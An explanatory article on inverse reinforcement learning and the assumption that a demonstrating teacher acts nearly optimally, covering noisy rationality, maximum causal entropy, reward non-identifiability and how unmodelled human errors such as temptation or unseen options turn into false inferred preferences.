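# The assumption that a teacher acts nearly optimally, and what it does for inferring preferences from behaviour

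## What has to be assumed to read preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. A learning system observes the actions of a person, the teacher, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function gives situations and actions numerical scores. To treat those actions as evidence of what the teacher wants, the system has to assume something about how the teacher decides what to do. Researchers call this assumption the behavioural model. In the usual model, the teacher acts optimally for their own preferences, apart from random noise.

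In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases instead of unobservable satisfaction. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one they bought. This inference assumes that the shopper is consistent, so they would not buy the rejected basket at other prices if they could still afford the preferred one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes IRL as roughly the counterpart of this notion of revealed preference.

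Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate his definition of the task as determining the reward function that an agent "is optimizing", given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. The definition itself therefore assumes optimality. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized the problem and gave three algorithms for solving it. They assumed optimal behaviour and identified a key difficulty, which is that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

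### Decision problems and the value of an action

A commuter goes home by train every evening. The direct train takes 50 minutes. Another route, with a change halfway, takes 40 minutes if she catches the connection, which she does four times in five, and 70 if she misses it.

The standard formal description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where she is, and at what time) and a set of actions (the trains she can board). Transition probabilities τ(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, including the one-in-five risk of a missed connection. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

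The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted reward to expect afterwards, provided that every later choice is the best available:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Suppose the commuter cares only about time, loses one point for every ten minutes, and has a γ of 1. The direct train is then worth −5, and the route with the change is worth 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−7) = −4.6. Changing trains is better by 0.4 points, or four minutes on average, so an optimal commuter with this reward function would change trains every evening.

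An observer sees a commuter board a direct train that takes four minutes longer than a route with a change. She may dislike changing trains enough to accept the extra four minutes. She may overrate the risk of missing the connection, or she may have been looking at her phone and boarded the first train that came. The observer sees the same thing in each case, but only the first involves a preference for direct trains.

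### The behavioural model as a likelihood

Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters. The learner starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and updates it on the behaviour:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) · P(R)

A behavioural model supplies the likelihood, P(behaviour | R), which is the probability that a teacher with reward function R would behave as observed. To compute it, Ramachandran and Amir, who put IRL in this form, assumed that the teacher is trying to maximise total reward (and is not, for instance, trying things out) and that the teacher's policy does not change over time. Under the second assumption, each choice is a separate piece of evidence, so the likelihoods multiply.

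In the commuter example, suppose the learner considers two hypotheses with equal prior probability. The first is that she cares only about time. The second is that she also dislikes changing trains, which lowers the value of the route with a change by one further point, to −5.6. The table gives the learner's probability for the second hypothesis after it has seen her take the direct train. The first row uses the noisy-optimality formula, which the next part explains, with its parameter β set to 1. The last row uses the same formula with the sign reversed.

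| Assumed behavioural model | After one evening | After five evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Better actions are likelier (β = 1) | 62% | 92% |
| Choices have nothing to do with reward (β = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Worse actions are likelier (β = −1) | 37% | 7% |

The five evenings are the same in every row. If the teacher's choices are unrelated to reward, the learner's prior stays the same however many journeys it observes. If the teacher tends to choose badly, the same journeys support the opposite conclusion. Nobody seriously proposes the last row as an account of commuters, but the learner rules it out using a belief about people that it held before it observed any journeys.

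### The three standard models

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The oldest is plain optimality:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)

The assumption of strict optimality is brittle. If the commuter takes the direct route on four evenings and the other route on the fifth, the only interpretation it allows is that she values the two routes exactly equally. With longer sequences of choices, there may easily be no reward function that fits, except trivial ones that make every option equally good.

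Noisy optimality, also called Boltzmann rationality, removes the brittleness by giving every action some probability:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher chooses better actions. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the model approaches strict optimality. Ramachandran and Amir, who used this formula as their likelihood, describe β as the learner's degree of confidence in the teacher's ability to choose well, which makes it an assumption rather than a measurement.

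The third model, maximum causal entropy, changes what the teacher is trying to do. The teacher maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that solves this problem again has an exponential form, π(a | s) ∝ exp(Qsoft(s, a)/α), but with a different notion of value:

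Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α ln Σₐ′ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′)/α) ]

Maximum causal entropy replaces the maximum in the ordinary definition of Q with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a kind of soft maximum. For a single choice with nothing after it, the two noisy models are the same, with α = 1/β, but over several steps they differ. For example, at one junction both onward trains are worth 0, and at another one train is worth 0 and the other −10. Noisy optimality rates the junctions equally because its Q assumes that the teacher will choose perfectly from then on, which is an odd assumption for an error-prone teacher to make. With α = 1, maximum causal entropy rates the first junction at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the second at almost exactly 0. In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate defend the model on these grounds, using a train example much like the commuter's. They argue that people of limited ability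 plausibly avoid plans that one mistake would ruin.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the model from a different starting point. Each step has a list of features, such as minutes spent or changes made, and the goal is to find a policy whose expected feature totals match the teacher's. Many policies do, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. The multipliers that enforce the match in this constrained optimisation act as weights in a reward function. The algorithm computes the soft policy for the current weights, compares its feature totals with the teacher's, raises the weight of any feature the teacher collects more of, and repeats until the totals agree.

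Causal entropy counts only the randomness in each of the teacher's actions, given what the teacher knows when taking it. This corrects an earlier version of the method, which maximised the entropy of whole trajectories and so also counted the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that the earlier version favours gambles when outcomes are uncertain. They also explain that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat a teacher's suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

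### What choice frequencies determine

With two options and no later consequences, noisy optimality is easy to invert. Let p be the fraction of occasions on which the teacher picks A over B. Then

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

If a teacher picks A over B 80% of the time, the reward gap between them is ln(0.8/0.2)/β, where a higher β means a more careful teacher. The gap is 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so a careful person with a mild preference can produce the same record as a careless person with a strong one. Observing more choices between A and B won't tell them apart.

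The ratio between two gaps can still be inferred without knowing β. If the same teacher picks C over D 94% of the time, the gap between C and D is about twice the gap between A and B. This assumes that β is the same for both pairs, which is false if the teacher finds one of the comparisons harder. The ratio also gives no basis for comparing two teachers.

The size of a preference can be estimated only from how often the teacher acts against it. The formula breaks down when a teacher picks A every time, because it then gives an infinite gap, so a finite record of perfect consistency sets no upper limit on how strongly the teacher prefers A.

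### Three things "approximately optimal" can mean

A teacher can be "approximately optimal" in at least three senses. The teacher may lose little value compared with the best policy, or may take better actions more often than worse ones. The teacher's departures from the best action may also be random, with no fixed direction, so that they average out over many observations. Noisy optimality combines the last two senses and adds an exact exponential shape. People who defend the near-optimality assumption often point out that humans mostly manage quite well, which may be true but isn't enough to justify the formulas above, because it doesn't establish all of these properties.

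Losing little value does not imply either of the others. The commuter who cares only about time might take the direct train every evening because she overestimates the risk of missing a connection. She loses four minutes on a journey of 46, which most people would call near enough to optimal. But she never takes the better route, and she always errs in the same direction. A learner that assumes noisy optimality will infer that she prefers direct trains, with more confidence after each evening.

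A person who chooses better options more often does not necessarily depart from the best one at random. A commuter who changes trains from Monday to Thursday and goes direct on Fridays, when she is tired, takes the faster route 80% of the time. The formula turns this into a gap in value of 1.39/β between the routes, but that figure depends on Friday being one of five working days, not on how much she values saving four minutes.

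*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the point about lost value for a teacher who is still finding out what is best. In one setting, the paper assumes only that the teacher's average loss per step, measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, shrinks to zero. A learner can then identify a nearly best action by copying the teacher's last one, but it cannot learn the rest of the rewards. The counterexample is a teacher who always takes the same action, which is optimal both if that action is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, and if all actions are worth the same. Whatever prediction method the learner uses, there is some such teacher for which its total error about the rewards grows in proportion to the time it spends watching.

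If the teacher is instead assumed to be noisily optimal, with estimates of the rewards that converge on the truth, the learner can recover the rewards of all the actions up to a constant. The average error goes to zero if the teacher learns fast enough. The proof requires a known β, and the error bound gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer, because in this model the learner finds out about the actions below the best one from the teacher's mistakes, and a teacher who rarely errs provides little of this information. What IRL can infer therefore depends mostly on the assumption about errors, and evidence that people usually do well for themselves does little to support or undermine that assumption.

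### What stays ambiguous with a perfect teacher

Even if the teacher is flawless, and the learner knows this and sees the whole policy, the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single it out. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, introduces the problem as inherently ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the behaviour.

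The crudest of them is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Under it all policies are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Rescaling is another source of ambiguity: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no decision. A subtler one is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

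In the commuter's case, with γ = 1, this could mean giving her three points for arriving at the junction and taking them away when she leaves. The two changes cancel on every route home, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change. In general, the extra terms cancel step by step until only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no policy can affect. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two reward functions rank all policies in a given environment identically if and only if one can turn the first into the second by positive rescaling, potential shaping, and shifting reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average reward the same.

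A perfect teacher's behaviour shows only which actions are best, not how the others compare, so it is consistent with more reward functions than the behaviour of a noisy teacher with a known β. If a noisy teacher chooses one of two actions 80% of the time, the reward can't be zero everywhere, because the teacher would then choose each action equally often. Rescaling the reward would also change how often the teacher chooses each action, so it can be detected. Potential shaping can't be detected even with a noisy teacher, because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

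How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the learner uses the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) find that it is harmless under all three standard models as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but they find no such guarantee for a new environment. For example, a commuter who avoids a route with a change may dislike changing trains or may dislike that particular junction. Both explanations lead to the same recommendation on the present timetable, but to different ones once the railway opens a route with a change somewhere else.

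Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so algorithms add an assumption about which ones to favour. Ng and Russell suggested heuristics that pick the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over all candidates. They show that, for an optimal and fully specified policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, in which most states are likely to have almost no reward.

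### Imitating a teacher and learning what they want

A wrong reward function is good enough for some purposes. If the aim is to build a machine that drives or flies as the expert does, the inferred reward is only a means to that end. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) promise performance close to the expert's but acknowledge that their method may never recover the expert's reward function.

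Learning what the teacher wants is more demanding. Ramachandran and Amir give the practical reason for attempting it, which is that a reward function is compact and can be used to compute a new policy when the environment changes. If the railway closes the direct line, a copy of the commuter's habits is useless, but a correct account of what she cares about can still be used to find the best remaining route. An incorrect account also carries over to new situations. If an imitator copies her misjudgement of the connection, she loses four minutes an evening until the timetable changes. A system that has recorded the misjudgement as a dislike of changing trains will apply that dislike to every journey it plans for her, including those where the connection is certain.

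## How errors left out of the model become false preferences

If a commuter misjudges a connection, a learner that assumes noisy optimality will infer that the commuter dislikes changing trains. On a larger scale, the same kind of mistaken inference can lead the learner to conclude the opposite of what a person prefers.

### Salad and doughnuts

Every lunchtime a woman chooses between a salad and a doughnut. She judges the salad to be better by 1 unit, but when the food is in front of her, temptation adds 2.39 to the doughnut's appeal, which puts it ahead by 1.39. With ordinary noise (β = 1), she takes the doughnut 80% of the time.

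The learner assumes noisy optimality with the correct noise parameter β, but its model has no term for temptation. It applies the formula for choice frequencies, gets ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and infers that doughnuts are better than salads by 1.39. The learner attributes the whole effect of temptation to the reward function because no other part of its model can account for it.

More observations make this worse. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for two hypotheses, the true one (salad better by 1) and the false one (doughnut better by 1.39). Under noisy optimality, the probability of choosing the doughnut is 27% if the true hypothesis holds and 80% if the false one does. Each doughnut multiplies the odds for the false hypothesis by about 3, and each salad divides them by about 3.7. After ten typical lunches, eight doughnuts and two salads, the odds are about 460 to 1 for the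 false hypothesis. After 100 lunches they are about 4 × 10²⁶ to 1. Even a learner that began with odds of a million to one for the true hypothesis would favour the false one after about 23 lunches.

Adjusting β does not help, because a different positive β rescales the inferred gap without changing its sign. If the learner estimates β along with the reward, the true reward function fits best when β is 0, which treats every lunch as a coin toss. Over 100 lunches, this still fits more than 200 million times worse than the false reward function. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a more flexible version of noisy optimality, in which each feature of the task has its own β to represent how much attention the teacher pays to that feature. A low β for healthiness would make the lunches weaker evidence about how much she values her health, but it would not make them evidence that she values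 it highly.

By contrast, a teacher who also prefers salad by 1 unit might be merely careless and take it 60% of the time. Over ten lunches, she will choose doughnuts more often than salad about one time in six, and the learner will then get her preference backwards. Over 100 lunches, the chance of this falls below 2%. If the learner assumes that β is 1, it will underestimate the size of her preference (0.41 instead of 1), but it will get the direction right, and more data will make it more confident in that correct answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which asks whether behaviour can reveal a person's biases at all, notes that work on imperfect demonstrators has tended to assume errors that can be overcome with more data.

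The doughnut example uses invented numbers, but its pattern is plausible. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports field experiments in two home grocery delivery programmes that found substantial inconsistency between the food people chose in advance and the food they chose for immediate delivery. Around half of the participants accepted an offer to commit to their advance choices. The more inconsistent people were less likely to want the commitment, which suggests that those with the largest self-control problems are less often aware of them. If so, the people whom a learner would misread most are also among the least likely to correct the mistake.

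### Why good predictions don't expose the mistake

The false reward function predicts that the woman will take the doughnut 80% of the time, and she does, so observing more lunches at the same counter would never reveal that the function is false.

The learner's error would show if she ordered the evening before, with no doughnut in sight. With the same noise but no temptation, she would order the salad 73% of the time, while the learner would expect her to order the doughnut 80% of the time. The error would also matter if a machine used the inferred reward function to order for her. The machine would serve her a doughnut every day, which by her own judgement is 1 unit a day worse than a salad. When she orders for herself with the doughnut in sight, she has a salad one day in five, so she loses an average of 0.8 units a day.

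In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting, in which a model has too little data and fits the noise. Misspecification error persists however much data there is. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve. There are more than enough points to determine the line, and it may fit well within that stretch. But a different stretch would have given a very different line, and neither line can be trusted beyond the points it was fitted to.

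A hidden quantity such as a reward function is harder still to infer correctly, because there is nothing to check it against. Steinhardt gives the example of a shop that infers customers' tastes in drinks from sales records that omit the weather. Customers switch to cold drinks on warm days because they want them then. The analyst's model might attribute the switching to another variable that rises and falls with the temperature. Its estimates of everyone's tastes might also become less certain, or the values it assigns to the drinks might move closer together so that random noise can account for the switching. In each case the model fits the sales, but the inferred tastes are wrong. Steinhardt points out that a variable in the model isn't the customer's utility function just because the analyst calls it "the utility function".

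He proposes that an inferred value should lead to good predictions in a wide range of situations, including ones that have not occurred. He admits that it is unclear how to train a system to meet this standard, since the situations that did not occur are mostly missing from the data. In the case of the woman at lunch, it would be easy to collect some advance orders. A learner with records of both her advance orders and her lunchtime choices would find that no single reward function fits both under its model. It would still need some reason to treat the lunchtime choices, rather than the advance orders, as the mistake.

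### Actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans apply this argument to IRL. They point out that a learner can be wrong not only about the teacher's rationality, but also about what the teacher did, knew, and was working towards.

If a learner's model wrongly treats an action as available to someone, the learner may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. Even recognising an action involves assumptions about the mind behind it. For example, a video of two pilots might show one of them hitting back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on the mental process that led to it, which the video doesn't show. A learner that uses off-the-shelf software to label the actions in the video adopts the assumptions built into that software about which movements are deliberate.

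Missing information has similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk and not a coffee. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Someone who takes a drug that is known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Several later methods infer mistaken beliefs along with goals, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes.

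Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit on whichever day she does it, and finishing later is very slightly worse than finishing sooner, so an optimal agent would do the task on the first day or never. Alice waits until the ninth day. One learner modelled her as optimal with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that she valued finishing the task too little to justify the work. Most people would take her finishing at the deadline as a sign that she had cared all along, but the learner's estimate only returned to about where it had started, because its model could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A second learner, whose model allowed for impatience, never became confident that she didn't care.

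Long-term plans are hard to infer partly because internet companies hold many short records of different people and far fewer complete records of one person over years. Someone's reading for a course may be recorded online when the exam and the job it led to are not. Steinhardt and Evans argue that plans also make inference fragile. Suppose a person does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily bring it below 99%. A learner that selects for accuracy would then choose the first model, which is entirely wrong about what the person wants and fails as soon as a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

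One objection is that in real life the details would favour the correct explanation. A student who cares about an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys reading textbooks, and a learner could notice this. One reply is that similar expectations have been wrong before. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet the most successful language models when this reply was written mostly treated text as a linear sequence, and they predicted the next word better than models with trees built in. The analogy shows that a truer explanation can predict less well, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

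Better prediction cannot resolve Steinhardt and Evans's last example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model on which Bob values smoking accurately predicts what he does in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones, so it would do well by Steinhardt's standard. Most people would still hesitate to say that Bob values smoking, and would not want a machine that assists him to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that a standard IRL algorithm would not learn a person's values even from unlimited data on what that person would do in other circumstances.

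### Options the teacher never had

Noisy optimality compares the teacher's choice with the alternatives, so the learner needs a list of them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when that list is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This happens because the denominator of the noisy-optimality formula sums over all the listed options, so including one she never considered makes her appear to have rejected it.

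The experiment compared different mistakes by simulating teachers and robots on four 20-by-20 grids. Some squares contained lava, one corner was the goal, and every step reduced the reward. The teacher demonstrated the best route on her own list of routes, and the robot inferred her reward function using a different list. The robot's regret was the value it lost by acting on this inference instead of the one it would have made with the correct list. Negative regret means the wrong list helped. Each kind of mistake had 24 trials.

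| Where the best option is | Robot's list compared with the teacher's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds options she did not have | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.06 |

Mistakes did little harm on average as long as the teacher's list included the best option. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret for the first two rows combined is exactly zero. The proof assumes that the teacher would choose the same option from either list, and that each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order. If the robot loses some amount in one trial, it gains the same amount in the trial where its list and the teacher's are swapped.

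The damage was greatest when the teacher lacked the best option and the robot also left out some of the options she did have. Her choice can then be the worst item on the robot's list. In one trial the teacher had only two routes, both long and both through a lot of lava, and chose the slightly less bad one. The robot's list included several shorter routes with less lava but not the one she had turned down. It inferred that she wanted long routes and liked lava, when in fact she wanted short routes and disliked lava. The highest regret in this group was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the robot's only mistake was to add options. A few trials with high regret account for most of the group's average of 2.06, which is very imprecise given a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 trials. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake.

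Freedman and colleagues suggest that an unsure designer should give the robot a long list of options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. The advice is reasonable for lists that differ at random, as theirs did, but they acknowledge that random lists are unrealistic. Human blind spots can make a long list harmful. The shopper's robot had too long a list, as did the robot in their one test of a realistic bias. In that test, the teacher considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because people take the word "goal" to mean the end. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the robot assumed that she had considered and rejected it. The robot's regret was 0.67, well above the average for lists that were merely too long.

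### Doing a task and teaching it

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may change how they act to help it learn. Someone showing a beginner how to cook chicken, for example, washes their hands more slowly and visibly than they would when just making dinner. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call behaviour meant to teach pedagogic and ordinary behaviour literal, and ask which is the safer assumption for a robot that can't tell them apart.

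Their example is a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes a literal person puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person is certain that it is forbidden. If the person is in fact literal and the grass is allowed, the second robot will therefore become certain half the time that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one will still learn for certain that the grass is allowed when it is, and will only be less sure than it could be when it isn't.

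Milli and Dragan prove that the ordering holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff U. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that assume each of them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person adapts their behaviour to help a literal robot, and the proof assumes that this does not lower the payoff. So a robot that wrongly assumes a literal person never gets a lower payoff than one that wrongly assumes a pedagogic person.

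They tested this on demonstrations that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected from sixty people recruited online for *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Participants moved through a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the player two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Half the participants played only for their own points. The other half, the teachers, also earned whatever a second person won after watching them. Teachers took detours across several safe colours and went back and forth over safe tiles, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Safe tiles carried no penalty, so the two groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task, learned the rewards better from the teachers.

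With these demonstrations, Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot did worst of all when people were only playing for points. When people were trying to teach, it still did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the pedagogic robot used a leading psychological model of teaching, with settings chosen to match these demonstrations.

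Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people playing for points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulation with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

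They also gave the pedagogic robot a blend of the two models. The blend predicted the demonstrations much better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer rewards worse. Their counterexample has two reward functions, three possible behaviours and nine observations. One model makes the observed behaviours four times as likely as the other does, but gives the correct reward functions a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148. The example relies on a prior that treats the two reward functions as equally common, although one of them accounts for six of the nine observations. With a prior that matched those frequencies, the model that predicts better would also infer better, 0.148 against 0.128. This particular reversal therefore needs a wrong prior as well as an imperfect model of the teacher.

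## The view that treating errors as random noise is good enough

With real people, Milli and Dragan's model of teaching inferred rewards no better than a simpler model of someone just doing the task. Results like this help to explain why many researchers keep assuming noisy optimality even though they know people err systematically. Any model of a person leaves something out, and a more detailed one can be wrong in more ways. On this view, a learner can treat whatever it doesn't understand about the teacher as noise, describe that noise with a single parameter β, and still learn most of what it needs.

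### The least committed model

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) justifies the exponential formula by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out of all the probability distributions that fit what is known.

Suppose a driver can get to work by routes that take 40, 50 or 60 minutes, and an observer knows only that his journeys average 46. He might take the 40-minute route 70% of the time and the 60-minute route 30%. Or he might take the 40-minute route 40% of the time and the 50-minute route 60%. Both patterns fit the average, but each assumes that he never uses one of the routes, and maximum entropy avoids such unsupported assumptions.

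In general, let f(ξ) be the list of features of a route ξ (minutes, tolls, turns) and f̄ the average that the observer has recorded. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ), subject to Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̄ and Σ P(ξ) = 1. Give the two constraints multipliers θ and λ, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

−ln P(ξ) − 1 + θ·f(ξ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ξ) and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

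P(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ξ′))

This is noisy optimality applied to whole routes, with θ·f(ξ) replacing β times the reward. For the driver, the solution gives the three routes probabilities of 55.4%, 29.2% and 15.4%. Each extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by 0.53, which corresponds to a weight of −0.64 per ten minutes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula by assuming the learner knows only that the teacher's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. The most spread-out distribution with that average shortfall is again noisy optimality. β is infinite when ε is zero, falls as ε grows, and reaches zero when the teacher does no better than chance. They conclude that noisy optimality is equivalent to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough.

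That conclusion seems too strong. The constraint fixes only the average loss, and someone who always takes the first acceptable option could have the same average loss with a very different pattern of choices. The derivation justifies noisy optimality as a starting point for a learner that knows nothing else about the teacher's errors. If the learner also knows, for instance, that doughnuts tempt people more when they are in sight, that adds a constraint, and the same principle then leads to a different distribution.

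The early applications were to driving. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model was used to infer a driver's next turn, his route to a known destination, and his destination when he had driven only part of the way. This was an advance at the time because the method could learn from records that Ziebart and colleagues called "inherently noisy and imperfect". But all three tasks are predictions, and a false account of what drivers want can predict their routes as well as a true one.

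### How people read one another

A different kind of support comes from psychology. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked whether people themselves infer goals by assuming approximately rational planning and working backwards from behaviour.

In the first experiment, sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the alien's way, and in some versions it had a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien going round it might equally have been heading for A or B. When a gap offered a shortcut to B, viewers who saw the alien go round the wall anyway thought B less likely. Their judgements depended on a route the alien could have taken but didn't, as inferences from the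 noisy-optimality formula do.

In the second experiment, another sixteen people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, twenty-three people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average judgements with three noisily optimal planning models and with a simple rule based only on the alien's latest move. The table gives the correlations.

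| Assumption about the alien | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best planning model does very well in each column, though which model is best varies. The simple rule comes close in the first two experiments because most of the paths pointed clearly at one goal. The planning model did better mainly on trials where the latest move was ambiguous and viewers had to remember the earlier ones.

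In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals fitted best at β = 2. The fixed-goal model couldn't represent a change of mind, so it could only treat detours as noise. A low estimate of β may therefore mean that the learner's list of possible goals is too short, rather than that the teacher is careless.

These experiments are about how people interpret behaviour. The experimenters designed the aliens' paths themselves, so the data can't show whether people plan nearly optimally. Baker and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that people may well be close to optimal at finding their way through a two-dimensional space, but also that people's mental models of each other may be cruder than the truth. The findings still give some support to treating errors as noise, because a machine that assumes noisy optimality would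 interpret simple movements much as a human onlooker would, so people might find its conclusions easier to anticipate. Onlookers can also make allowances for temptation or forgetfulness, but nothing in the mazes required it.

### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Perhaps the strongest practical argument is that noisy optimality applies to far more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options. The learner needs a list of those options, and a rule ψ, which they call the grounding, to translate each option c into something the robot could do. Then

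P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Pushes a robot arm off its path | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
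| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that could have led to it |

The last row covers cases such as a clean carpet beside a worn path. A robot that has never seen anyone cross the room can infer from the carpet that people avoid walking on it.

The formula also gives sensible readings of ordinary speech. A robot that stays still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because "stay still" is among the things the person could have said.

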